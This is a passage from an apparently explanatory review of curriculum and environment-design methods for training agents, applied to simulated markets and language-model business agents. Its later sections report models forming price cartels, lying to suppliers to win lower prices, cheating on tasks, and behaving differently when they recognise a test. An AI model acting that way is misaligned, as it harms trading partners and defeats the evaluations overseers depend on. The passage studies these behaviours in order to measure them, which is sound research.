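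In a complicated economy, nobody knows the best achievable return, so designers have to estimate regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a second agent alongside the first and used the difference between their returns as the estimate. A third network designed the environments and received that difference as its reward, so it got no reward for an environment that neither agent could solve. According to *PACE* (2026), this three-way training is often unstable and computationally intensive.

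Prioritised level replay needs no network to design scenarios. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, had the program remember the scenarios it had already tried and return to the most useful ones:

1. Before each episode, decide at random whether to try a new scenario or replay an old one.
2. Run the policy in that scenario and update it.
3. Score the scenario by how far the agent's forecasts of its own return were wrong.
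4. When replaying, favour scenarios that have high scores or that the agent has not met for a long time.

Old scores need refreshing because they describe an earlier version of the policy. The probability of replaying scenario i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ),

where rank 1 is the highest score, c is the number of episodes so far, Cᵢ is the episode in which scenario i last appeared, and β and ρ are settings. Suppose that there are three scenarios, last played 2, 10 and 88 episodes ago in order of rank, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Their probabilities are 49, 26 and 25 per cent. The third scenario has nearly caught up with the second because its score is so old.

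The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, the video game benchmark. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same formula to sample its stored levels.

Later versions changed the score so that it comes closer to regret. Let b(s) be the agent's forecast of its return from state s. The surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·b(sₜ₊₁) − b(sₜ),

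and the estimate known as positive value loss is

(1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ),

where T is the length of the run and λ is a setting that reduces the weight of later surprises. The estimate counts only the moments from which things went better than the agent had forecast. The main alternative subtracts the forecast from the highest return the agent has ever had in that scenario. If a firm once earned 30 and now expects 18, the estimated regret is 12.

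*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gave a theoretical guarantee for a version of this replay in which the program scores new scenarios but trains the agent only on replayed ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the selection of scenarios can improve against the other, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. In practice, nobody can be sure that training has reached an equilibrium.

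### Editing scenarios

Replay can only reuse scenarios that random generation has already produced. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, also edits them. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then tests the agent on the edited level without training it there, and keeps the level if the estimated regret is high. Repeated edits can turn an empty room into a difficult maze.

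Agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of the held-out mazes designed by people, while those trained with replay alone solved less than 80 per cent. In a simulated economy, an edit might raise a tax by one point, move a rule change by ten days or replace one rival. For the rare collapse above, the program could start from a scenario with low cash and a tight breaker, then find the weak demand through a few edits.

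But ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, and markets often violate this assumption. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the interest rate can decide whether the economy collapses, and small edits could miss the transition. In SWARM, by contrast, moving the breaker threshold from 0.65 to 0.80 changed nothing, so small edits in that range would give the search no direction. Designers should therefore include some large edits as well.

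### When the estimates are wrong

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the usual estimates pick useful scenarios. The researchers trained a robot to navigate among obstacles, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's score with the robot's success rate. The estimate based on the highest past return tended to rise slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was only weakly related to whether the robot solved a level some of the time, and it gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot forecast poorly because it could see so little of its surroundings, a limitation that traders share.

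They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability s, its learnability is

s(1 − s).

Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from these and the other half at random. It repeats the test after every 50 rounds of training. The method beat replay and random sampling in all four sets of tasks. In the multi-robot version, the closest to an economy, the earlier adaptive methods had failed to beat random sampling.

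Learnability is hard to apply to a market because it requires a clear success or failure, and profit is a matter of degree. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns over repeated runs of the same scenario. But if customers are unpredictable, profits vary even under a perfect policy, so the program could keep choosing scenarios that are merely noisy.

Testing scenarios may also require too much computation to be practical. Running 5,000 scenarios to choose the next batch takes little computation in a fast navigation simulator but a great deal when language models play every firm. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, address this by training the teacher, the program that designs the scenarios, partly on synthetic records of how students respond. Their method beat the alternatives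 in several domains with fewer real interactions.

Poor training results sometimes come from the learner rather than the choice of scenarios. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) found that replay in a set of complex physics tasks kept selecting tasks the agent was unlikely to learn. As training continued, the agent's network weights grew and its forecasts became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones. When the researchers limited the size of the weights and changed how the agent learned its forecasts, results improved for replay, ACCEL and learnability sampling, with no change to how tasks were chosen. A team that compares ways of choosing scenarios using an unstable learner may therefore blame the selection method for problems caused by the learner.

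### Regret when the co-players learn

With co-players, regret has to name them:

Regret(π, σ, θ) = max V(π′, σ, θ) − V(π, σ, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′, σ is the co-players' policies and θ now covers only the environment. The definition is clear as long as σ stays fixed. If the co-players learn, it is unclear which σ to use for the best achievable return.

Suppose two firms charge the same price and each earn 30 a day. A firm that undercuts earns 50 a day as long as its rival does nothing, so over ten days a firm that holds its price has a regret of 10 × (50 − 30) = 200. But if the rival matches the cut after one day and both then earn 5 a day, undercutting yields 50 + 9 × 5 = 95, compared with 300 for holding the price. If these are the only two options, holding the price has zero regret. A search for high-regret scenarios that assumes the rival won't respond would keep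 training the firm to start price wars.

A practical difficulty comes on top of this. A score measured against last week's rival may say little about today's. MAESTRO, the method that Samvelyan and colleagues developed for two-player games, deals with this by freezing the rivals:

1. Keep a population of earlier copies of the agent, each with its own list of high-regret environments.
2. Choose the rival whose list contains the highest regret, but give every other rival a minimum chance too.
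3. Either replay an environment from that rival's list, or generate a new one and score it against that rival.
4. Train the agent only on the replayed pairs.
5. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the current agent with an empty list.

MAESTRO agents outperformed agents trained with six combinations of simpler methods in a laser tag game and a car race, on layouts and tracks that none of the agents had seen. On average across four laser tag layouts and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the layout or track being tested. As the rivals improved, the program began choosing smaller laser tag arenas, where players meet sooner. A search over layouts alone would have been less likely to make this shift.

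The theoretical guarantee covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Trade usually benefits both sides, and most markets have more than two participants. The rivals are also former versions of one agent, so none of them will trade in a style the agent never tried.

Searching for high regret can also produce co-players that nobody would meet in practice. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) studied this in cooperative games, where a program trains new teammates to maximise the agent's regret. A teammate can do this through sabotage, cooperating perfectly with its ideal partner but ruining the game as soon as anyone behaves differently. The agent then has high regret but learns little about cooperation.

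Part of the remedy is to reward the teammate for regret plus λ times the return it achieves with its ideal partner. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst is 0, the teammate and its ideal partner must achieve at least 100·λ/(λ + 1), which is 50 for λ = 1 and 80 for λ = 4. This alone does not prevent sabotage, so the method also measures both quantities from every situation that arises in training, not just from the start of the game. Agents trained this way did substantially better with unfamiliar teammates in Overcooked and a food-gathering game. A market designer would need a similar limit to exclude rivals that bankrupt themselves just to hurt the agent.

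A simpler definition of regret may be enough for testing a finished policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) describes MADRID, which looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong policy for simulated football. MADRID compared TiZero's results with those of several fixed reference policies in the same situation, then edited the situations where TiZero fell furthest behind. One weakness it found involved offside positions. This kind of regret is easy to measure, but it can only reveal mistakes that at least one reference policy avoids.

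### Why minimax-regret training can stall

Even a perfect measure of regret can misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at one of its two ends, where the agent can't see which. The agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and loses 1 otherwise, so guessing earns 0 on average. A policy that knew the answer would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and practice cannot reduce it.

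The agent could still improve in ordinary mazes, but the reward there is at most 0.9, so their regret is lower. A search for the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes. Training stalls because the policy's worst-case regret is already as small as it can be, even though the policy may be very bad at ordinary mazes. An economy could have a similar problem if a firm had to order stock before learning whether the government would tax it.

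The refinement that Beukman and colleagues propose works in rounds:

1. Train until worst-case regret stops falling.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the scenarios selected so far.
3. Remove those scenarios, and minimise worst-case regret over the rest without changing the fixed behaviour.
4. Repeat until no scenarios remain, or for a set number of rounds.

The original guarantee still holds because the policy never changes in the scenarios where regret was highest, and the worst case among the remaining scenarios can only improve or stay the same. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and in some scenarios it could see the answer. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the scenarios with a hidden answer, where the stakes were ten times higher. The agent then did little better than guessing, even when it could see the answer.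 With the refinement, it always chose correctly when the answer was visible.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stalling, and they acknowledge that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to consistently select such scenarios. Their algorithm also requires information about which situations can arise in each scenario, and this would be hard to work out in a market with many agents.

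### How oversampling distorts beliefs

When an agent can't see some condition, its best action depends on how likely that condition is, and it learns the likelihood from its training scenarios. Suppose that crashes follow 2 per cent of trading days in reality, and that prices dip beforehand in 90 per cent of crashes but also on 10 per cent of ordinary days. After a dip, the true probability of a crash is

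0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 per cent.

If the designers make crashes follow half of all training days, the same calculation gives 90 per cent. The agent will learn to sell at almost every dip. More training adapts it further to a world where crashes are common.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) analyses how changing the frequency of conditions in training can bias an agent's policy. If the agent can tell which condition it is in, the change does not affect the best policy, provided that every real condition still appears in training. The bias affects only conditions that remain uncertain when the agent has to act.

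In the first experiment, an agent crossed a series of rooms and then ate either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70 per cent of the time and the banana 30 per cent. The reward was 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana, so always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. If training made the apple correct 80 per cent of the time, the averages would be 2.4 and 2, and the agent would learn to choose the apple, which is the worse choice at the true rate of 70 per cent. Regret-based replay kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and the agents trained with it did worst.

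The simplest correction is to let the search choose the visible parts of a scenario, such as the number of rooms, and to draw the hidden parts at their real frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding, and it worked well with the fruit. However, the agent rarely practises under hidden conditions that are rare and dangerous.

Their second correction, SAMPLR, permits that practice while removing the bias:

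1. Choose a scenario by regret, for example a race track with a lot of invisible ice.
2. At each step, use the real frequency of ice and everything the agent has experienced so far to calculate how likely ice is on the rest of the track.
3. Copy the current situation into a second simulator and redraw the hidden ice according to those probabilities.
4. Apply the agent's action there, and train the agent on that result.
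5. Continue the actual run on the original icy track.

The agent encounters unusual situations but learns from consequences that match its evidence. The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs. The real share of icy track averaged about 6 per cent.

| Icy share of the track | Random sampling | Regret-based replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
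| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in realistic conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Ordinary replay exposed the agent to less ice than random sampling did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore larger estimated regrets. Designers can't assume that searching for high-regret scenarios will find the extreme ones.

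SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any situation, and knowledge of the real frequencies. Most simulated economies could meet the first requirement, though the program would also have to copy every co-player's memory. If the hidden condition is a rival's strategy, redrawing it requires working out which strategies fit the rival's past behaviour, which is much harder than redrawing whether there is ice.

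### Realistic, worst or most instructive?

Researchers disagree about which scenarios agents should train on most. Training on each scenario as often as it occurs in deployment directly targets average performance there and gives the agent accurate beliefs about conditions it can't observe, but it requires someone to know those frequencies. *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that fitting a simulated market to real prices typically takes thousands of runs. Markets run by AI agents would be harder to fit because they have almost no price history, unlike the markets used in such work, which have long records.

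The argument for minimizing worst-case regret is strongest when scenario frequencies are unknown or a rare failure would be catastrophic, because the guarantee holds for any mixture of the scenarios. The guarantee may be weak if much is hidden from the policy, and in ordinary conditions it ensures only that regret stays within the worst-case limit.

Sampling by learnability is mainly a way to use training time efficiently. It comes with no guarantee, and it gives zero priority to a scenario the agent always fails, even if a better policy would succeed there. It can also serve the other two aims. In the single-robot tests, all methods had similar success rates over 10,000 random solvable levels, but learnability sampling did better on the levels where each method was weakest.

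In the same tests, regret did as well as learnability when Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimate with a near-exact measure and excluded impossible levels. This suggests that better estimates could make regret-based methods competitive. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate that identifies difficult levels more reliably, and reports better results, especially in large environments. But better estimates would also make the stalling problem more likely, because the inaccuracy of current estimates partly prevents it.

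Designers can resolve much of the disagreement by treating the parts of a scenario differently. They can draw hidden conditions at realistic frequencies and vary visible ones, such as a published tax rate, as widely as they like. They can also reserve a fixed share of the runs for combinations known to be dangerous and another share for an adaptive search for unknown ones. They then have to estimate the average score in deployment from separate runs at realistic frequencies or from weighted results.

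When nobody knows how often a hidden condition occurs, designers can calculate the frequency at which the best action changes. If every plausible frequency is on the same side of that threshold, they don't need a precise estimate. In the fruit task, the banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 10/13, or 77 per cent, of the time. If the true figure is 70 per cent, training with 60 per cent would do no harm, but training with 80 per cent would reduce the agent's return by almost a third.

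## Do language-model agents hold up when market conditions change?

Agents trained entirely in one simulator tend to fail elsewhere because of what their training scenarios had in common. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text about price wars, cartels and bankruptcies, and may never have been run in that simulator before. If it fails, the cause may be its prompt, behavior learned in earlier training on other tasks, or the software that connects it to the market. More practice in the same simulator wouldn't necessarily fix any of these.

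In an early example, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, which are each simple tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The failures did not cluster around the point where the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably didn't cause them.

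For agents like these, the prompt is part of the scenario. Changing one instruction can matter as much as changing a tax rate.

### Two prompts and three kinds of buyer

Karten and colleagues varied both the prompt and the market in Agent Bazaar's five-firm economy. Some firms, which they call stabilising firms, ran on a prompt that instructs the model to keep its price above unit cost whatever its rivals do and includes the firm's best past days. They varied the number of stabilising firms (0, 1, 3 or 5) and the number of sellers each buyer compares (1, 3 or 5), with three seeds for each combination. The table gives the share of firms that went bankrupt in three of the twelve combinations.

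| Sellers compared | Stabilising firms | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT 5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0 | 87% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | over 65% | over 65% | over 65% |

Most of Sonnet's firms failed when buyers compared five sellers, even though all of them had the stabilising prompt. A researcher who tested only the scenario in the middle row would miss this and conclude that Sonnet keeps markets stable without help.

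The prompt also made a large difference. When buyers compared three sellers, giving all five Gemini firms the stabilising prompt cut bankruptcies from 87 to 7 per cent. The same model could therefore avoid the crash, but did not do so by default.

Each combination covers only 15 firms, so one bankruptcy changes the rate by almost 7 points. With three sellers compared, GPT did worse with three stabilising firms (over 80 per cent bankrupt) than with none (67 per cent), but the gap could be only three firms. Sonnet's lack of bankruptcies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if 63 per cent of all runs had at least one bankruptcy, three runs in a row without any would still happen 5 per cent of the time. The jump in bankruptcies between three and five sellers is much harder to explain by chance.

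### Why comparison shopping bankrupts sellers

Karten and colleagues explain this jump by more aggressive undercutting. Simple arithmetic suggests another reason, which would apply to any sellers. Because buyers pick at random which firms to compare, they divide like this if all five prices differ and nobody runs out of stock:

| Firm | Compare 1 | Compare 3 | Compare 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 20% | 60% | 100% |
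| Second | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fourth | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Dearest | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column follows from the ten ways to pick three firms out of five. Six of them include the cheapest firm, three more include the second cheapest, and one includes neither.

The stabilising prompt tells firms not to cut prices when their rivals do. That is good advice when some buyers never see the lower price, but when buyers compare all five firms, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day. A prompt tuned in the three-seller market could therefore make things worse in the five-seller one.

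### Training a model to hold its price

Because the prompt failed in harder markets, Karten and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. Training ran for 27 rounds of 32 episodes, and each episode lasted 32 simulated days. A frozen copy of the untrained model supplied the opponents. The curriculum made the market harder as more firms survived:

| Firms surviving | Markets used next |
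|---|---|
| Below 60% | All five firms stabilising |
| Above 60% | 60% with five stabilising firms, 40% with four |
| Above 75% | 40% with five, 30% with four, 30% with three |
| Above 85% | A full mix, including two and one |

They measured stability as

(1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility),

with volatility scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The untrained model scored 0.39. Training in the easy setting, where all five firms were stabilising, raised this to 0.64, and training on the mixed curriculum raised it to 0.62. The paper doesn't report how much such scores vary between training runs, so the gap of 0.02 does not show that variety helped or hurt.

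The trained firms also helped their rivals, raising the survival rate of ordinary firms in the same market from zero to 68 per cent. On a combined score for stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit, the trained model ranked first of 20 with 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Sonnet scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. The score is an average over many market settings, so a model could score well overall but still do poorly when buyers compare five sellers.

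The curriculum varied only the number of stabilising firms. It did not vary the number of sellers each buyer compares, which had a large effect in the sweep. Starting cash was always 500, and the opponents never learned. The episodes were also shorter than the 51 days a firm starting with 500 can last without sales, so the model had little chance to learn during training that holding its price for too long can bankrupt the firm.

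During training, the unit cost was always 1 and prices settled near 2.00. The model may have learned to charge about 2, to charge twice the unit cost, or to stay safely above cost. All three lead to the same price when the unit cost is 1. If the cost rose to 2.50 during a run, a firm that had learned to charge 2 would lose 0.50 on every sale.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the trained model in markets where other agents keep adapting. Their simulation also leaves out order books, differences between goods and linked changes in demand, and they expect the failures to be worse in real markets.

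### Fake sellers

Agent Bazaar's other market tests buyers. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps, and one dishonest operator controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. These fake sellers advertise poor cars as good ones. When a fake seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the operator replaces it with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8.

The operator took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three fake sellers and 10 to 17 per cent with nine, even though it then ran three-quarters of all sellers. Buyers limited its share partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per step to six. Prompting buyers to check each listing's price and reputation cut the operator's share by about 30 per cent when half the sellers were fake.

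Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's detection rate for fake sellers from 88 to 92 per cent. Detection stayed high as the curriculum increased the number of fakes from three to about seven, which Karten and colleagues take to suggest that the strategy does not depend on a particular number. But the fakes always used the same trick. A seller that earned a good reputation honestly before starting to cheat would be a harder test. The trained model also bought from honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so refusing trades may account for some of its safety.

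### A town where almost nobody changed a price

In the simulated town that Regmi and colleagues built, the agents responded too little to changes in demand. The researchers compared runs with 0.5, 2 and 6 tourists arriving per hour. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high at the highest rate as at the lowest, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and those businesses took in 3.07 times as much on average. Wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could be chance. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu items, however many tourists came.

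Regmi and colleagues conclude that money stops at the firm because agents rarely use the tools that would pass it on. Only about 18 of roughly 28,000 tool calls in a run set a price. They note that menu prices are sticky by design and that they haven't separated this effect from the agents' own reluctance to change prices. Agent Bazaar requires every firm to set a price every day, while an owner in Regmi and colleagues' town can ignore the price tool. The same model might therefore look reckless in one simulator and passive in the other.

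An easy test would be to remind owners in the prompt that they can raise wages when business is good. Regmi and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

Agents' invitations to talk failed 94 to 97 per cent of the time, mainly because the platform limits the number of conversations. The agents received the same readable error message thousands of times but kept sending invitations at about the same rate.

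Replacing the model that ran the town, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and economic tools failed about twice as often. Success in Rehm's fishery also depended heavily on the model. But some of the difference between models can come from software faults. At first, 24 per cent of gpt-oss's outputs were malformed, and a separate fault corrupted 16 to 35 per cent of its actions. The researchers fixed most of these problems before the comparison, since they might otherwise have mistaken them for poor economic judgement.

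The length of the run also matters. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964, so the ranking looked almost fixed. The correlation was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, but all four 12-week runs had lower correlations than all nine two-week runs. If length made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 715.

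### Vending machines with rivals

The AI testing company Andon Labs now runs two versions of the vending test. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these average final balances from September:

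| Model | Alone (six runs) | In the Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned less with rivals. The balances of GPT-6 Sol and Grok were about a quarter lower and that of Opus about an eighth lower, which put Opus ahead of Grok by $164. That lead means little because the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists margins of error of about $1,100 to $2,100 for its top models, even when averaged over five runs.

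The models' conduct changed more clearly than their ranking. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The rivals had changed too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Opus 5 competed against Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The change in rivals may explain part of the improvement, but about thirty refusals suggest that the model itself had changed.

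Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It told one that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when the real price was $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. Because the lie got the model a lower price, a useful variation would include suppliers who check such claims with one another.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributed this kind of misconduct to training environments that reward it. This is an interpretation, since the company did not run the training. Its results do show that conduct improved in Claude Opus 4.8 and got worse again in the next model, Fable 5, so a safe result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

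Suppliers can go out of business during the simulated year, so models face some changing conditions. But every run starts from the same position, and averaging six runs doesn't show how a model would perform if it started with $50 or paid a much higher daily fee.

### Training in many environments

In research on language-model agents, an environment usually means a whole kind of task, such as browsing the web or writing software, so changing the tax rate in one simulated market would count as variation within an environment.

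*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning substantially improved agents' performance on new tasks in the same environment, especially when training went from easy tasks to hard ones. The agents' skills transferred less reliably to unfamiliar environments. Training in several environments, either one after another or all together, helped considerably. Agents trained in sequence also kept their performance in the earlier environments.

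This resembles the results from grid games, where training on more layouts helped agents with new layouts but did not reliably prepare them for everything else. It suggests that varying cash and taxes in one market should help agents in that market, but preparing them for other kinds of trade may take several different simulators. Which simulators to add is less clear. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examines which factors determine how well agents do in unfamiliar domains, and calls for tests with more domains and model sizes to see whether its findings generalize. More variety could also favour reward-seeking, if the toy model of training described earlier is right.

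### Agents that recognise the test

A language model may realise that the economy is simulated. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of clue: the format of the task, memory of a published benchmark, and a context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. Larger models rely more on context.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it could not get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40 per cent more for the same goods. It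 finished twelfth with $9,628, compared with $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Andon Labs said the model's caution explained only part of the poor result. Even so, recognising a test may lower a score as well as raise it, and a model that suspects every supplier in a simulation is fake might do better in a real market.

Recognising a test can also improve a model's conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

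Anthropic's own audits also found that, in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

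*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models in Vending-Bench Arena deceived others even though they knew they were in a simulation.

### Can varied scenarios hide the test?

Varying the numbers in a simulated economy makes remembered answers less useful, but it probably does little to hide the simulation. Fable 5.2 remembered the structure of the demand model, and neither that structure nor the message format would change with the elasticities the program drew. Adding more crises might even make the test easier to spot, because a year when two suppliers fail, demand collapses and the tax doubles looks staged.

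If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a simulation, no simulated scenario that it recognises will reveal this. Its generalisation gap could be zero even if it behaved quite differently in a real market.

Designers can measure how easily a model can recognise their scenarios as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected records of their colleagues' real work with a coding assistant. They then ran summaries of the same tasks, along with purpose-built test scenarios, in their testing software. A model compared pairs of records and judged which was more likely to come from a test. If the model can't tell real work from the same work in the testing software but easily spots the purpose-built scenarios, it is recognising the scenarios rather than the software.

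A market designer could make the same comparison by testing whether the model can tell simulated trading records from those of real trading agents. If it picks out the simulated record 95 per cent of the time with ten scenarios and still does so with a thousand, the extra scenarios have added variety without making the simulation harder to recognise.

Another approach is to measure how behaviour changes between scenarios instead of relying on its overall rate. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, independently varied 12 features of 11 test environments, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of its users, and tested 23 models. They estimated the probability that a model would do something its users had not sanctioned as

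P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)),

where b is a baseline for that model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. In this formula, each feature multiplies the odds of misconduct by a fixed amount.

To see why this helps, suppose that a price war doubles the odds that an agent lies to a supplier, and that recognising the test divides those odds by 6.8, as the benchmark line did for the odds of Fable 5.2 cheating.

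| | Calm market | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't recognise the test | 20% | 33% |
| Agent recognises the test | 3.5% | 6.8% |

The rates in the second row are far too low to predict real behaviour, but they still show that a price war doubles the odds of misbehaviour. This comparison is valid only if the agent is equally suspicious of being tested in both markets. If the price war looks like a test, the agent may behave better there, and the comparison would then understate how much a price war increases misbehaviour.

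Järviniemi and colleagues also found that features with no strategic importance, such as how the prompt told the model to reason, predicted misconduct about as well as strategic ones. Designers who vary only the market could therefore miss much of what affects these agents' behavior, so they should also vary the wording of the prompt.

Andon Labs has also begun testing models without a simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The first five businesses it lists had made at most four sales each, and all were losing money. Researchers can't rerun a month in a real market with a different tax, so real markets can't replace simulated scenarios, but they can supply the records that designers need to check how recognisable those scenarios are.

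## What does a good score on unseen scenarios establish?

A good held-out score shows that an agent does well in scenarios like those in the test, mixed in roughly the proportions the testers chose. Whether it shows anything more depends on how the test scenarios differ from the training ones. We learn very little if an agent trained with taxes of 4 and 5 per cent does well at 4.5 per cent, but a lot more if it does well under a kind of tax that was not in its training.

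### Five ways to be new

Designers should run a held-out test only once they have stopped changing the policy. Suppose they train a trader only among copies of itself, with starting cash of 100 to 1,000 and a breaker threshold of 0.20 to 0.50. They leave out every scenario that combines cash below 300 with a threshold below 0.30. They can then test the trader on five kinds of new scenario.

| What is new | Example | How a narrow policy could still pass |
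|---|---|---|
| A value inside the trained range | Cash of 640, threshold of 0.37 | By acting as it did in the nearest training scenarios |
| A value outside the range | Threshold of 0.75 | If the best behaviour doesn't change beyond 0.50 |
| A combination | Cash of 150, threshold of 0.22 | If cash and the threshold affect results separately |
| A rule | A breaker that halts the whole market | If halts are too rare to matter |
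| Co-players | Traders from another developer | If those traders behave like its own copies |

Tests inside the trained range are the easiest to build and the weakest. A trader whose proxy goal is to stay just under the threshold would pass any number of them. Performance can drop sharply outside that range. For example, the driving agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained were almost perfect except when their destinations were behind them.

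New combinations are harder to define. Ten parameters, each either high or low, give 1,024 combinations, and 200 random training scenarios cover only about 180 of them. Most scenarios in a random test are therefore new combinations. But any two settings will have appeared together in about 50 training scenarios, so the test gives little evidence about performance on unfamiliar pairs. To test an unfamiliar pair, designers have to keep it out of training, as in the example above of low cash and a tight threshold.

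It also helps to test new rules and new rivals separately, so that the cause of any fall in the score is clear.

### The same world with different company

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, isolates the effect of new co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) splits each scenario into two parts. The substrate is the world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a group of agents that the agents under test have never met. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but never with the background population.

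Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the developer of a trading agent is in the same position. Melting Pot therefore has three kinds of test:

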